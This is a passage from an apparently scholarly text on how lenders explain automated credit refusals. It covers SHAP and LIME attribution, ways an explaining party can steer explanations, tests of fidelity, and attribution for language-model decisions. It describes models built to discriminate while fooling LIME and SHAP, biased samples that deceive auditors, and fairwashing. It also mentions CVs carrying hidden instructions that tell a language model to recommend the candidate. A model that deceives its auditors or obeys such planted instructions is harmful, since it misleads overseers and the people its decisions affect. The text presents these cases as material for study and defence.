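A bank that can choose which true reason to give an applicant has some control over what the applicant learns. In practice it has far more, because the organisation that must provide the explanation usually also owns the model, holds the data and chooses the attribution method. It can shape the explanation by choosing among legitimate methods and settings, by redescribing the model's inputs, or by building a model or data sample that makes the explanation misleading. The third is dishonest, but a lender could do either of the first two without noticing.

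### Choosing among defensible explanations

When engineers debug a model, everyone involved wants the explanation to be as informative as possible. When a bank explains a refusal, the applicant may want to contest it, and the bank would rather they couldn't. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations after the fact cannot serve the law's purposes when interests conflict like this. They mean explanations that a separate method, such as LIME or SHAP, produces once the model has given its output. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

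1. An explanation helps someone to contest a decision, do better next time or trust the system only if it is correct.
2. When interests conflict, the explaining party wants an explanation that nobody can use against it.
3. A complicated model has no single correct explanation, because many methods and settings are equally defensible.
4. So the explaining party can pick the defensible explanation that suits it, and an outsider can't show that it is wrong.
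5. Anyone with enough access to check the explanation could test the model directly and wouldn't need the explanation.
6. So explanations after the fact cannot do their job when interests conflict.

Small demonstrations support step 3. In a public dataset of German loan applicants, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP attributions differed even for a patient on whom the two models agreed. The explaining party can also choose the baseline and the attribution method, which gives it still more freedom.

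Step 2 holds more strongly for some refusals than for others. A lender has little to gain from disguising its reason when it refuses an applicant because of high debt. Bordt and colleagues accept that repeated dealings give the explaining party a reason to be accurate, but warn that an exchange over an automated decision may happen only once. An applicant often deals with a lender only once, but a regulator can read thousands of the lender's notices. The conflict is sharpest, and an accurate explanation matters most, when the model relies on something unlawful or embarrassing.

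The move from step 3 to step 4 assumes that the explaining party chooses the inputs, the baseline and the value function. Once someone else fixes these settings, a model's Shapley values for an applicant are determined, and a lender that reports different values is wrong, even if the settings are only conventions.

Step 5 doesn't account for the applicant, who has no access to the model. A regulator's tests might show that a lender treats men and women alike, but not why any particular applicant was refused. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations also helped auditors by significantly reducing the average number of times they had to query the model. But the paper leaves auditing with incorrect explanations to future work, so it doesn't show that explanations help an auditor who distrusts the company.

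The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that people can't use explanations to hold a company to account if the company makes every choice behind them and nobody else can check the result. American lenders are close to this position because Regulation B leaves the choice of method largely to them.

Even if a regulator fixed the attribution method, the lender could still choose the model. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tested how easily an analyst could find an accurate model with a convenient explanation. For each of 23 public datasets, they trained a standard random forest and identified the input with the highest average absolute SHAP value. They then ran automated model-building software for an hour and looked for models that were more accurate than the random forest but no longer ranked that input in the top three. They found none for about a third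 of the datasets, but for a similar share, nearly every more accurate model qualified. When they searched for high accuracy and a low attribution for that input together, they succeeded on 15 datasets, taking under six minutes on 14 of them.

Simulations by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the trick works only when inputs carry overlapping information, as with the correlated inputs that changed places after retraining. Their paper presents no evidence that anyone uses it in practice.

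A lender that deploys the model it finds this way can explain it truthfully. If the model relies less on age than the alternatives, its attributions for age should be smaller. But the lender might still refuse the same people because the model uses proxies for age, which an auditor could check by comparing refusal rates. The practice is more clearly misleading in research, where readers take the ranking as evidence about the world. In a dataset on heart disease, several of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

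### Redescribing the inputs

Suppose a model refuses applicants only if they are under 25 (A) and own neither a house nor a car that could serve as security (B). The reference applicant is over 25 and owns both. A refusal requires both A and B, so each gets one half, as the debt ratio and the missed payment did at the 40% cut-off.

Now the lender replaces the "no security" column with two columns, "no house" and "no car". The model still makes the same decision about every applicant, but a refusal now requires three marks, and each completes the set in a third of the orders. Age's share falls from one half to one third, while the two security columns together get two thirds. If B is split into k columns, age gets 1/(k + 1). If the rule covered nine kinds of property and each had its own column, age would get one tenth, the same as every other column, so a lender that gave four reasons could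 fill the list without mentioning age.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, apply the same arithmetic to markets in training data, where a seller who registers under two names can raise their share of a payment from one half to two thirds. They prove that no payment rule can both give every registered name its exact Shapley value and stop sellers from gaining this way. Under the Banzhaf value, a seller in this example gains nothing by splitting in two and loses by splitting further. But the Banzhaf value doesn't help our applicant, because the lender wants to shrink the number for age, and adding a second security column cuts age's Banzhaf value from one half to one quarter.

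A lender can also change how precisely a column records a value. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied this with census data from Virginia. They predicted whether 46,144 people earned more than $50,000, and whether 25,524 people had public health insurance. In one group of experiments, they kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. For one person, age dropped from the most important input to the fifth when they sorted ages into 12 equally wide bands and replaced each age with the median for its band.

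Hwang and colleagues then used software to search for the age bands that would push age furthest down the ranking, and tried merging racial categories to do the same for race. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. They also checked how often the attributions still implied the model's original yes or no. The attributions did so for at least 98% of people with the merged racial categories, and for 89% to 97% with the age bands.

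That check is lenient because it requires only that the model's outputs for the altered record and the person's real record fall on the same side of the cut-off. The attributions describe the output for the altered record, so an auditor who compared their total with the person's actual score could catch more of the alterations.

In other experiments, retraining the model on ages grouped into broad bands moved age by up to 20 places in the ranking. Some of that shift may be genuine, because the bands give the model less information about age.

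### Models and samples built to mislead

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered records, which often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest company could exploit this difference by using a model that discriminates when given real people's records but not when given altered ones.

They started with models that used only one sensitive input: race for 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, racial make-up for 1,994 US communities, and gender for 1,000 German loan applicants. They then disguised each model and tested it on cases that they had set aside. These are the results when the disguise directed attention to one harmless input:

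| Data | LIME: harmless input ranked first | LIME: same answer as the undisguised model | SHAP: harmless input ranked first | SHAP: same answer as the undisguised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's attribution for race went from −0.42 to 0, although race still determined the model's answer. SHAP was harder to manipulate. When Slack and colleagues spread the credit over two harmless inputs, race was no longer the top-ranked input for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. The disguise against SHAP also changed the model's answer for up to a quarter of real cases.

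These models were extreme, and anyone who compared their decisions by race or gender would have noticed the discrimination at once. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on LIME or SHAP to find discrimination, but they don't show that a company could hide it from other tests. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports similar failures. In nine of its ten experiments, LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive input first in at most 5% of cases. The disguise did not work against the paper's own explanation method.

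In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) manipulated the baseline without changing the model. In their scenario, an auditor knows that a model gives one group worse results and wants to know how much of the gap comes directly from the sensitive input. For privacy reasons, the company hands over only a sample of its records, and it chooses the sample to make that input's attribution small. The auditor can still reproduce the company's figures by running SHAP on the sample.

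Across 46 trials on four datasets, the median reduction in the sensitive input's attribution was about 90% for race among criminal defendants and for age among a Portuguese bank's customers. It was about 50% for gender in US income data and for racial make-up in the communities data. The auditor used two standard statistical tests and consistently failed to detect the selection. However, the auditor could compare only the model's outputs for the sample with its outputs for the full data, and the company knew which tests to expect. The technique also applies only to interventional attributions.

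A company can also publish a simpler, fairer-looking model as an explanation of the real one, a practice known as *fairwashing*. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that the simpler model could rationalise later unfair decisions, and even those of other models, which makes fairwashing hard to detect.

### Which remedies close which route

No single remedy deals with everything:

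| Remedy | Choice of method and settings | Redescribed inputs | Model built to mislead | Biased sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protocol that a regulator fixes in advance | Closed, except for the choice of model | Closed if it fixes the groups of inputs | Open | Closed if the lender doesn't draw the sample |
| An auditor who can run the model on independent records | Closed for the audit, except for the choice of model | Closed for the audit | Open if the auditor relies on LIME or SHAP; mostly closed if the auditor compares decisions | Closed |
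| Detection tests | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed |
| A cryptographic proof | Closed only after the lender has committed to its choices | Open | Open | Open |

Under a fixed protocol, a regulator would set the method, the baseline and the groups of inputs before lenders explained any decisions. Fixing the groups prevents a lender from changing the result by describing the same information in more or fewer columns. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes *quotient games*, in which the players are groups of inputs. If "security" is one player, age gets one half however many columns the lender uses for security.

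Burnat and Davidson propose a similar repair for data markets and point out its weakness. Software can spot copies and near-copies, but the parts of a clean split needn't resemble each other. A search for similar columns might never connect "no house" with "no car", so someone who understands lending has to define the groups, and that person shouldn't work for the lender.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that analysts register their plans in advance. This would restrict the choice of model too, but only if the plan covered every model the software might try.

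A fixed protocol does not protect against a model built to mislead, and could even help a dishonest company by giving it a known target. In tests by Slack and colleagues, models that fooled LIME did not fool SHAP, but modest changes to SHAP's settings made no difference. An auditor would therefore benefit from keeping a very different method in reserve.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that auditors who see only decisions and explanations can need a very large number of cases to check whether the explanations are accurate. A LIME explanation holds only for cases close to the applicant's, so an auditor needs other cases from the same neighbourhood to test it. If one applicant in a million falls there, the auditor needs about a million random cases to expect one. Neighbourhoods are often this small or smaller when a model has many inputs, so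 applicants who pooled their refusal letters would learn very little about whether their explanations were accurate. The proof doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no definite neighbourhood.

An auditor who can run the model on chosen records and read the outputs is in a much better position. The auditor can then pick the method, the groups and the sample, and can compare decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. Access without that comparison isn't enough. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when all the predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations after the fact.

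*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, hold that a rigorous audit requires more. Deceptive models are a good reason to agree, since a code review could in principle reveal a component that treats altered records differently. Lenders will object that their models are trade secrets, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already provides a way to handle that objection. According to Bordt and colleagues, however, even an examiner with all the code and training data would struggle to argue that the lender should have chosen a different, equally accurate model.

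An auditor also needs to know that the company is answering queries with the model it uses on customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking the answers against a second source of information. In tests on income data, a simulated company altered its answers just enough to pass a common fairness threshold. The check caught the company 80% of the time when it altered answers at random and 57% of the time when it shifted scores. To detect whether a company picked its model for the explanations it gives, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer train many plausible alternatives and see whether the reported attribution is an outlier. An outlier is a reason to investigate, though it could have an innocent cause.

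Cryptography can show whether a company ran the calculation it declared. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), a citizen proves that their income is below $30,000 to qualify for a benefit, without disclosing the exact amount.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LIME. The bank first publishes a *commitment*, a string that reveals nothing about the model but binds the bank to it. With each refusal, the bank sends the explanation and a proof that it followed the declared method on the committed model. The bank and the customer both contribute to the random numbers used to generate LIME's altered records, so the bank can't keep redrawing them until it gets a convenient result. For small neural networks,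 producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. *ZK-Value* (2026) extends the approach to Shapley-type scores for training data.

These proofs stop a bank from deciding with one model and explaining another, and from departing from its declared method. They don't show that the method was sensible or that the columns described the applicant fairly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't prevent a bank from training a model to produce innocent explanations for biased decisions, and the bank could attach a valid proof to each of those explanations.

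## Experiments on whether attributions match the model

*Fidelity*, which some researchers call faithfulness, is how well an attribution matches what the model does when its inputs change. It is hard to measure because nothing inside a model records the true contribution of each input. A valid cryptographic proof doesn't establish the fidelity of a bank's attributions. We can check that software has computed Shapley values correctly, but that check doesn't show whether they describe the model's behaviour better than other numbers would.

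Because the true contributions are unknown, experimenters test attributions indirectly. Some build models that must rely on certain inputs and check whether the attributions identify them. Others remove inputs and measure the change in the output, randomize the model's parameters to see whether the attributions change, or check whether different attribution methods agree.

### Models with a planted answer

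Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, forced image models to rely on a known part of each picture:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and label them at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicts the label.
2. Alter all the pictures with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of some area.
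3. Train a model on the result.
4. If the model is accurate, it must be using the alteration, so nearly all the attribution should fall on the altered area.

The researchers trained 100 models, of which 70 were more than 95% accurate. SHAP did best of the five methods they tested, which included LIME, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered area. That area covered 40% of the picture on average, so a method that spread attribution at random would have scored about 40%. The remaining 31% of SHAP's attribution went to parts of the picture that had no connection with the label.

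The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A similar weakness could matter in lending, where lacking a mortgage or a long credit history can count against someone. But attributions may be more accurate for credit models than the 69% suggests, because those models have only dozens or hundreds of inputs. Each photograph had about 50,000 pixels, so many small errors could add up to a large share of the attribution.

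Newer benchmarks test attributions on tabular data where the correct answers are built in. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses small handcrafted models whose behaviour is known in advance, most of them with ten inputs. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) argues that many earlier tabular benchmarks can't test an attribution for a single case because they specify only which inputs matter overall. It instead proposes intervening on an input and measuring that input's marginal contribution to the output.

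This makes the correct answers depend on one definition of contribution. When we restored each of our loan applicant's marks separately, the estimated risk fell by 36, 42 and 12 points. A benchmark that used those falls as the correct answers would score the exact Shapley values of 22, 25 and 5 as wrong, even though they rank the inputs in the same order.

A benchmark can also discard information that an applicant needs. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and other methods after converting every attribution to a positive share of the total. This puts the methods on the same scale, but the results no longer show whether a method counted a point in the applicant's favour as a reason to refuse.

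### Removing inputs

Most real models have no planted answer, so researchers often remove inputs instead, in order of attribution from largest to smallest, and record how fast the output changes. If we remove our applicant's missed payment first and then the debt ratio, the estimated risk falls from 62% to 20% and then to 10%. If we remove the time in the job first and then the debt ratio, it falls to 50% and then to 20%. The faster fall counts as evidence for the first ranking.

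Zhou and colleagues point out that this test fails when either of two inputs would be enough to produce the decision. Our second bank refuses if either the AI or the reviewer flags a file, so when both do, removing one flag doesn't change the decision. The test would therefore rate whichever flag we removed first as useless.

Removal can also create impossible records, as interventional attributions do. Credit utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov note that replacing one of these three figures alone therefore produces a record no applicant could have.

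Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). After each removal of the inputs that a method ranks highest, the test retrains the model five times and measures how much accuracy it loses. Because the retrained model has learned from data with the same gaps, the gaps no longer make the test inputs unlike its training data.

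Some results from this kind of test seem to count strongly against attribution methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, on a set of small photographs, a model kept its original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed, using either integrated gradients or a version of SHAP for neural networks to select them.

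But retraining tests what the data contain, not what the original model used. Suppose a lender's model relies on how many payments were 30 days late, and the credit file also shows how many were 60 days late. Without the first count, a retrained model may do just as well by using the second. The first count would then look unimportant, even though the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every redundant input is removed, and Zhou and colleagues criticise the test for the same reason. Credit files contain many such overlapping records, so retraining is a poor way to check the reasons for a refusal.

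*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test persistently favours blurry attributions, which further weakens the image results. The photograph experiment is consistent with this bias, because the researchers' own method matched the leading ones once they smoothed its attributions.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested a much weaker requirement, that attributions should change when the model does. They replaced a neural network's learned parameters with random numbers, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compared the attributions before and after. Another test compared attributions from a normal network with those from one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods for highlighting parts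 of images, including guided backpropagation, turned out not to depend on the model or its training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Failing is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing was never strong evidence for a method, because one that turned the model's internal numbers into arbitrary attributions would pass too.

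### Explanation tools for lending models

The most useful evidence on refusal notices comes from FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), which updates a paper from April 2022, tested tools that lenders could buy or download at the time. The tests used a national credit agency's records on more than 600,000 people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012.

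The researchers trained four models to predict serious default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each. A larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, used 652 each. The researchers then treated as refused 3,000 applicants whose risk XGBoost estimated at above 10%. They tested nine tools for explaining these refusals, five supplied by companies and four open-source. Six used SHAP and three used LIME. For each applicant and model, the researchers used every tool to identify four inputs behind the refusal, the number of reasons typically listed in refusal notices.

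Blattner and colleagues defined fidelity as the ability to reliably identify inputs that are relevant to a model's prediction. They tested it in two ways:

- *Neighbours.* Find another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model would approve the neighbour, other inputs must have mattered to the refusal.
- *Changes.* Shift the four inputs in the applicant's favour, then see how far the estimated risk falls and how many applicants the model would now approve.

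They compared the results with those for four inputs picked at random. These are the averages for the two models with 652 inputs and for the logistic regression:

| | SHAP (four tools) | LIME (three tools) | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models with 652 inputs** | | | |
| Neighbours approved | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in estimated risk, in percentage points | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Refused applicants approved after the changes | 13% | 3% | 2% |
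| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Neighbours approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Change in estimated risk, in percentage points | −7 | −12 | +1 |
| Refused applicants approved after the changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the larger models, the four SHAP tools did far better than chance, but LIME did only slightly better than chance. LIME did much better on logistic regression, perhaps because it uses a linear approximation.

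The SHAP column covers only the tools that chose the inputs with the largest positive attributions, meaning those that raised the applicant's estimated risk the most. The other two SHAP tools ignored whether an attribution was positive or negative, so they could list something in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. With the worse of those two, the larger models would have approved 24% of neighbours. A lender can therefore have reasonable attributions and still send poor notices because of how it selects from them.

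A tool could pass the neighbour test by naming inputs that the model never reads. In our earlier example, the model used the debt ratio and ignored card use, and the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Someone who matched a refused applicant on card use would probably have a high debt ratio too, so the model would usually refuse both. The test would then support naming card use as a reason for the refusal.

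The second test catches this mistake, since changing an unused input doesn't affect the model's output. Blattner and colleagues also ran it on the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. On the larger models, changing the inputs named by the four SHAP tools always lowered the estimated risk more than changing their closest correlates did. For LIME, this was true in only 56% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the SHAP tools identified inputs the models used, not just inputs correlated with them.

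### Whether the named inputs moved the decision

Changing the four inputs named by the best tool would have brought approval for only 15% of refused applicants on the larger models. The tool may still have named the right inputs, because many applicants were far above the 10% cut-off, and changing four inputs in a model with 652 can rarely alter the result much. For models that the companies had built themselves, this share ranged from 11% to 38%.

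The researchers also asked companies to suggest changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes per applicant, which would have led to approval in 80% of cases. For XGBoost, they suggested an average of 62, which would have worked in 36% of cases. One company's tool reached 98% for XGBoost but suggested an average of 235 changes per applicant. About a quarter of the changes suggested for XGBoost were larger than any one-year change in the data.

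These suggestions had little in common with the reasons for refusal. For 37% of applicants under XGBoost, the changes suggested by the same company would have included none of the four inputs behind their refusal. This agrees with what Cheon and colleagues found on other credit data.

The study's main limitation is that nobody knew the true contributions, so Blattner and colleagues could show that some tools beat others, and that they beat random or correlated inputs, but not that any tool had found the most important inputs. The credit agency also made the researchers hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so the researchers couldn't test the final step of turning inputs into the reasons that applicants read. The study's models were also checked much less than a lender's own would be.

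### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), interviewed data scientists about explanation methods that give conflicting answers, and 84% said they came across such conflicts in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) summarises their argument that these conflicts leave practitioners with little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any.

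In the lending study's larger models, two of the better SHAP tools typically shared 1.8 of the four inputs each named for the same applicant, while two LIME tools shared 0.3. This disagreement could change the reasons a notice gives, but some of it hardly matters. For example, one tool may name 30-day delinquencies and another 60-day ones, and a notice could describe both as late payments.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between the better tools disappears when they allow for related inputs, but their figures for grouped inputs only partly support this. When they sorted inputs into 14 categories by description, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, the overlap between the tools' reasons rose from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four, which removes about a fifth of the disagreement. The overlap reached 3.1 with four categories based on the type of loan, but with so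 few categories, high overlap is almost unavoidable. So even with the more sensible grouping into 14 categories, nearly two of an applicant's four reasons could differ depending on which of the better tools the lender had bought.

Agreement between explanation tools would not prove that they match the model either, because they can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may reduce confusion for users, but agreement that a developer has trained for is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) tests whether rankings of inputs survive retraining by comparing them across 100 credit models trained with different random seeds. A stable ranking can still be wrong for the model that refused someone credit.

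### Whether the metrics agree

In the lending study, different ways of measuring fidelity didn't always favour the same explanations, as they should if fidelity were one well-defined property. For the logistic regression, SHAP did better than LIME on neighbours, but LIME's inputs lowered the estimated risk by more and got more applicants approved. A lender relying on one test would therefore choose a different tool for that model than a lender relying on the other.

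Recent benchmarks also rank methods differently depending on the metric. *VARSHAP* (2025), which promotes a variant of SHAP, ranked methods on several metrics across a range of models. One version of ordinary SHAP had an overall average rank of 3.74 (lower is better), ahead of LIME at between 5.51 and 5.81 depending on its settings. But on individual metrics, the same version of SHAP had average ranks from 2.00 to 6.63, so someone could choose a metric to support either recommending or dismissing SHAP.

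*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a fidelity score from −1 to 1 to measure how well attributions match the changes in a prediction when inputs change. Even a high score, such as 0.9, depends on which input changes the evaluator tries.

Shanklin and colleagues explain why such conflicts arise. They analyse eight metrics and sort them into three kinds, depending on whether:

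- attributions should predict how much the output changes;
- disturbing the named inputs should move the output;
- the named inputs alone should be enough to preserve the output.

They also prove that common metrics of the three kinds can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

One of their lending examples makes this concrete. A model adds 3 units of risk for a past delinquency and 2.5 for recent credit inquiries. It adds another 4 if the applicant has both a short credit history and high utilisation, but nothing for either alone. (The units are log-odds, a scale on which credit models often add up risk.) The exact Shapley values are 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries and 2 each for the short history and the high utilisation. If a notice can give two reasons, we can compare three possible pairs:

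| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Fall in risk if both are removed | Risk that remains if only these two are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency, short history | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A metric based on removing the named inputs ranks the second pair higher, while a metric based on keeping only them ranks the first pair higher, as do the Shapley values. Every figure is exact, so better software would not resolve the disagreement.

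The choice affects what an applicant learns. Suppose the utilisation figure is a clerical error. Correcting it would lower the risk by 4 units, as much as correcting the short history and more than correcting any other single entry. But a notice based on the Shapley values would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking inputs by the effect of removing each one can also miss inputs that matter. If either of two bad marks is enough to trigger a penalty, removing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice.

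Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring fidelity is not enough, because an evaluator must first decide what an explanation claims about the model. This seems right, and it fits the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a correct attribution can be useless for predicting how small changes to an input affect the model's output. A lender that reports a fidelity score should therefore say which claim it tested.

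### How accurate a notice has to be

No law discussed here sets a minimum fidelity score. Regulation B's commentary requires accurate reasons but does not prescribe a test of accuracy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 circular, since withdrawn, reminded lenders to validate methods that only approximate a model but did not specify how.

An average score would be a poor legal standard because a lender owes each applicant accurate reasons. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and its tool gives the right reason for 99% of them, 1,000 people still get a wrong one. We also can't convert the results above into an error rate for notices, because a model refusing 96% of an applicant's neighbours doesn't mean that 96% of the notices are correct.

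The accuracy needed depends on what the lender tells the applicant:

- *"Your debt ratio was a reason."* The model must use the debt ratio, and this applicant's ratio must have raised the estimated risk compared with the chosen reference. A lender can check both by running its model, so it has little excuse for getting them wrong.
- *"These were the principal reasons."* The method must not leave out an input that mattered much more than one it included. Swapping two nearly equal inputs at the bottom of the list does little harm.
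- *"These are the reasons in order of importance."* The errors must be smaller than the gaps between the inputs, as with the ranked factors that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. Too small a sample of random orders can reverse the top two inputs, as in our loan example.
- *"The missed payment accounts for 25 of the 52 points."* The figure itself must be accurate, and the lender must state the reference and the method behind it.

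The better tools in the lending study offer reasonable support for statements of the first kind, but the study doesn't establish that these tools are accurate enough for the other three kinds.

A lender can get better evidence about its own tool by testing it on models that are certain to rely on known inputs, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. For example, the lender could take its past applications, replace the real outcomes with ones that depend only on two chosen inputs, and train a model on the result. If the tool doesn't name those two inputs for nearly every refusal, the lender shouldn't use it for notices. A pass would be less conclusive, because the real model is likely to be more complicated.

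### Models that need less explaining

A lender can remove sampling error by computing attributions exactly, though this doesn't help with interactions, as the example of the two-reason notice showed. For models made of decision trees, Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version of TreeSHAP by default. Grouping inputs can make exact calculation practical for other models too. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilisation as a single input, and a model with six such groups has only 64 combinations to run for each comparison applicant.

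A scorecard goes further because it has no interactions to divide, although the choice of comparison group can still change the main reason.

Using a simple model doesn't help if the lender then explains it with a general-purpose tool. Anyone can inspect the weights of a logistic regression, but when the better SHAP tools in the lending study were applied to one, they agreed on only 2.4 of their four inputs on average. The companies used SHAP differently, and one considered only certain types of input. A lender with a simple model would do better to calculate the reasons directly from its weights.

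The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. Blattner and colleagues' results give some idea of how much less, although their study wasn't designed to test interpretable models. Given one applicant who later defaulted and one who didn't, the logistic regression rated the defaulter as riskier 82% of the time, while XGBoost did so 87% of the time. One company built a model with just 20 inputs, using a method designed to make it easier to interpret. The results don't identify the companies' models by type, but the least accurate of the six got at least 84% of such pairs right. The 20-input model therefore scored at most about three percentage points below XGBoost, which used 652 inputs.

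## Decisions made by language models

So far, the bank's model has read a few fields on a form. A bank could instead give a language model the whole case file (the form, a credit report, payslips and a letter from the applicant) and instructions setting out the bank's lending policy. The model then writes a few paragraphs ending in "approve" or "refuse". An employer can do the same with a CV and a job description.

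A file like this has no fixed list of inputs, so an analyst who wants attributions must first decide what the players are. They could be words, sentences, documents or instructions, and the choice changes the shares. Suppose the instruction is "Refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year", and the credit report has two relevant sentences, one about a missed payment and one giving its date. The model refuses only if it has all three sentences, because without the date it can't tell whether the rule applies. These are the Shapley values for the refusal:

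| Players | Share of the instruction | Share of the credit report |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only, with the instruction always present | – | 100% |
| The instruction and the documents | 50% | 50% |
| Sentences, including the instruction | 33% | 67% |

Splitting a column lowered age's share in the same way, but loan data at least comes already divided into columns. The instruction creates a new difficulty because it acts as a cut-off or a fixed rule but appears in the same text as the facts about the applicant. If the instruction counts as a player, part of the credit goes to the people who wrote the policy. For a refusal notice, it makes more sense to keep the instruction fixed, since the applicant wants to know which facts counted against them under the bank's actual policy.

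Case files also repeat facts. If the credit report and the applicant's letter both mention the same missed payment, a test that deletes one sentence at a time may give both mentions a score of zero. The test can avoid this by treating each fact as a player and deleting every mention of it together.

### Deleting parts of a text

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies an approach much like LIME's to text. It deletes random selections of sentences and calculates the probability that the model would still produce its original response. It then fits a linear model to the log-odds of that response, using a technique that sets most coefficients to zero.

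In one example, ContextCite needed only 32 random deletions for a text of 98 sentences, whereas an exact Shapley calculation would need about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations. The shortcut works because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarising tasks, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including the model's attention weights. It also gave the top score to a planted malicious instruction more than 95% of the time, which could help an employer find CVs with hidden text telling the model to recommend the candidate.

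Those tasks are not decisions, and the scores need careful interpretation when the response is a refusal. A score of 1.25 on the log-odds scale could mean that deleting a sentence lowers the chance of refusal from 70% to 40%, or only from 99% to 97%. Deleting sentences at random with equal chances also gives scores close to Banzhaf values, which need not add up to the total.

A less obvious problem arises when the model writes its reasons before its decision. ContextCite can score a single statement, such as the final "refuse", but it then holds the earlier part of the response fixed. If that part mentions the missed payment, the model can still read about it there after the analyst deletes it from the file, so the score would understate how much the missed payment mattered. An analyst can avoid this by having the model generate the whole response again after each deletion, which takes more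 computation.

Removing part of a text may also change the meaning of the rest. If an applicant writes, "I missed a payment in March. The lender has since confirmed that this was its own mistake," deleting the second sentence turns the first into an admission. Deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment" reverses the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call deletion a design choice and mention placeholders as an alternative, but replacing an applicant's income with a placeholder might itself make a model more cautious.

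*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to rewrite a question, either leaving out a fact or replacing it. The two edits can give different results. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale, where the low-income man asks for help, and asks which man is incompetent. The three models tested almost always answered that they couldn't tell. When the rewritten question left out the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often picked the man asking for help. When it swapped their wealth, so that the man asking for help was rich, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick him as in the original question, but still picked him much less often than when wealth was left out. Leaving wealth out measures the effect of mentioning it at all, while swapping it measures the effect of which man is rich, which is what a test for unequal treatment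 needs to measure.

### One application, many runs

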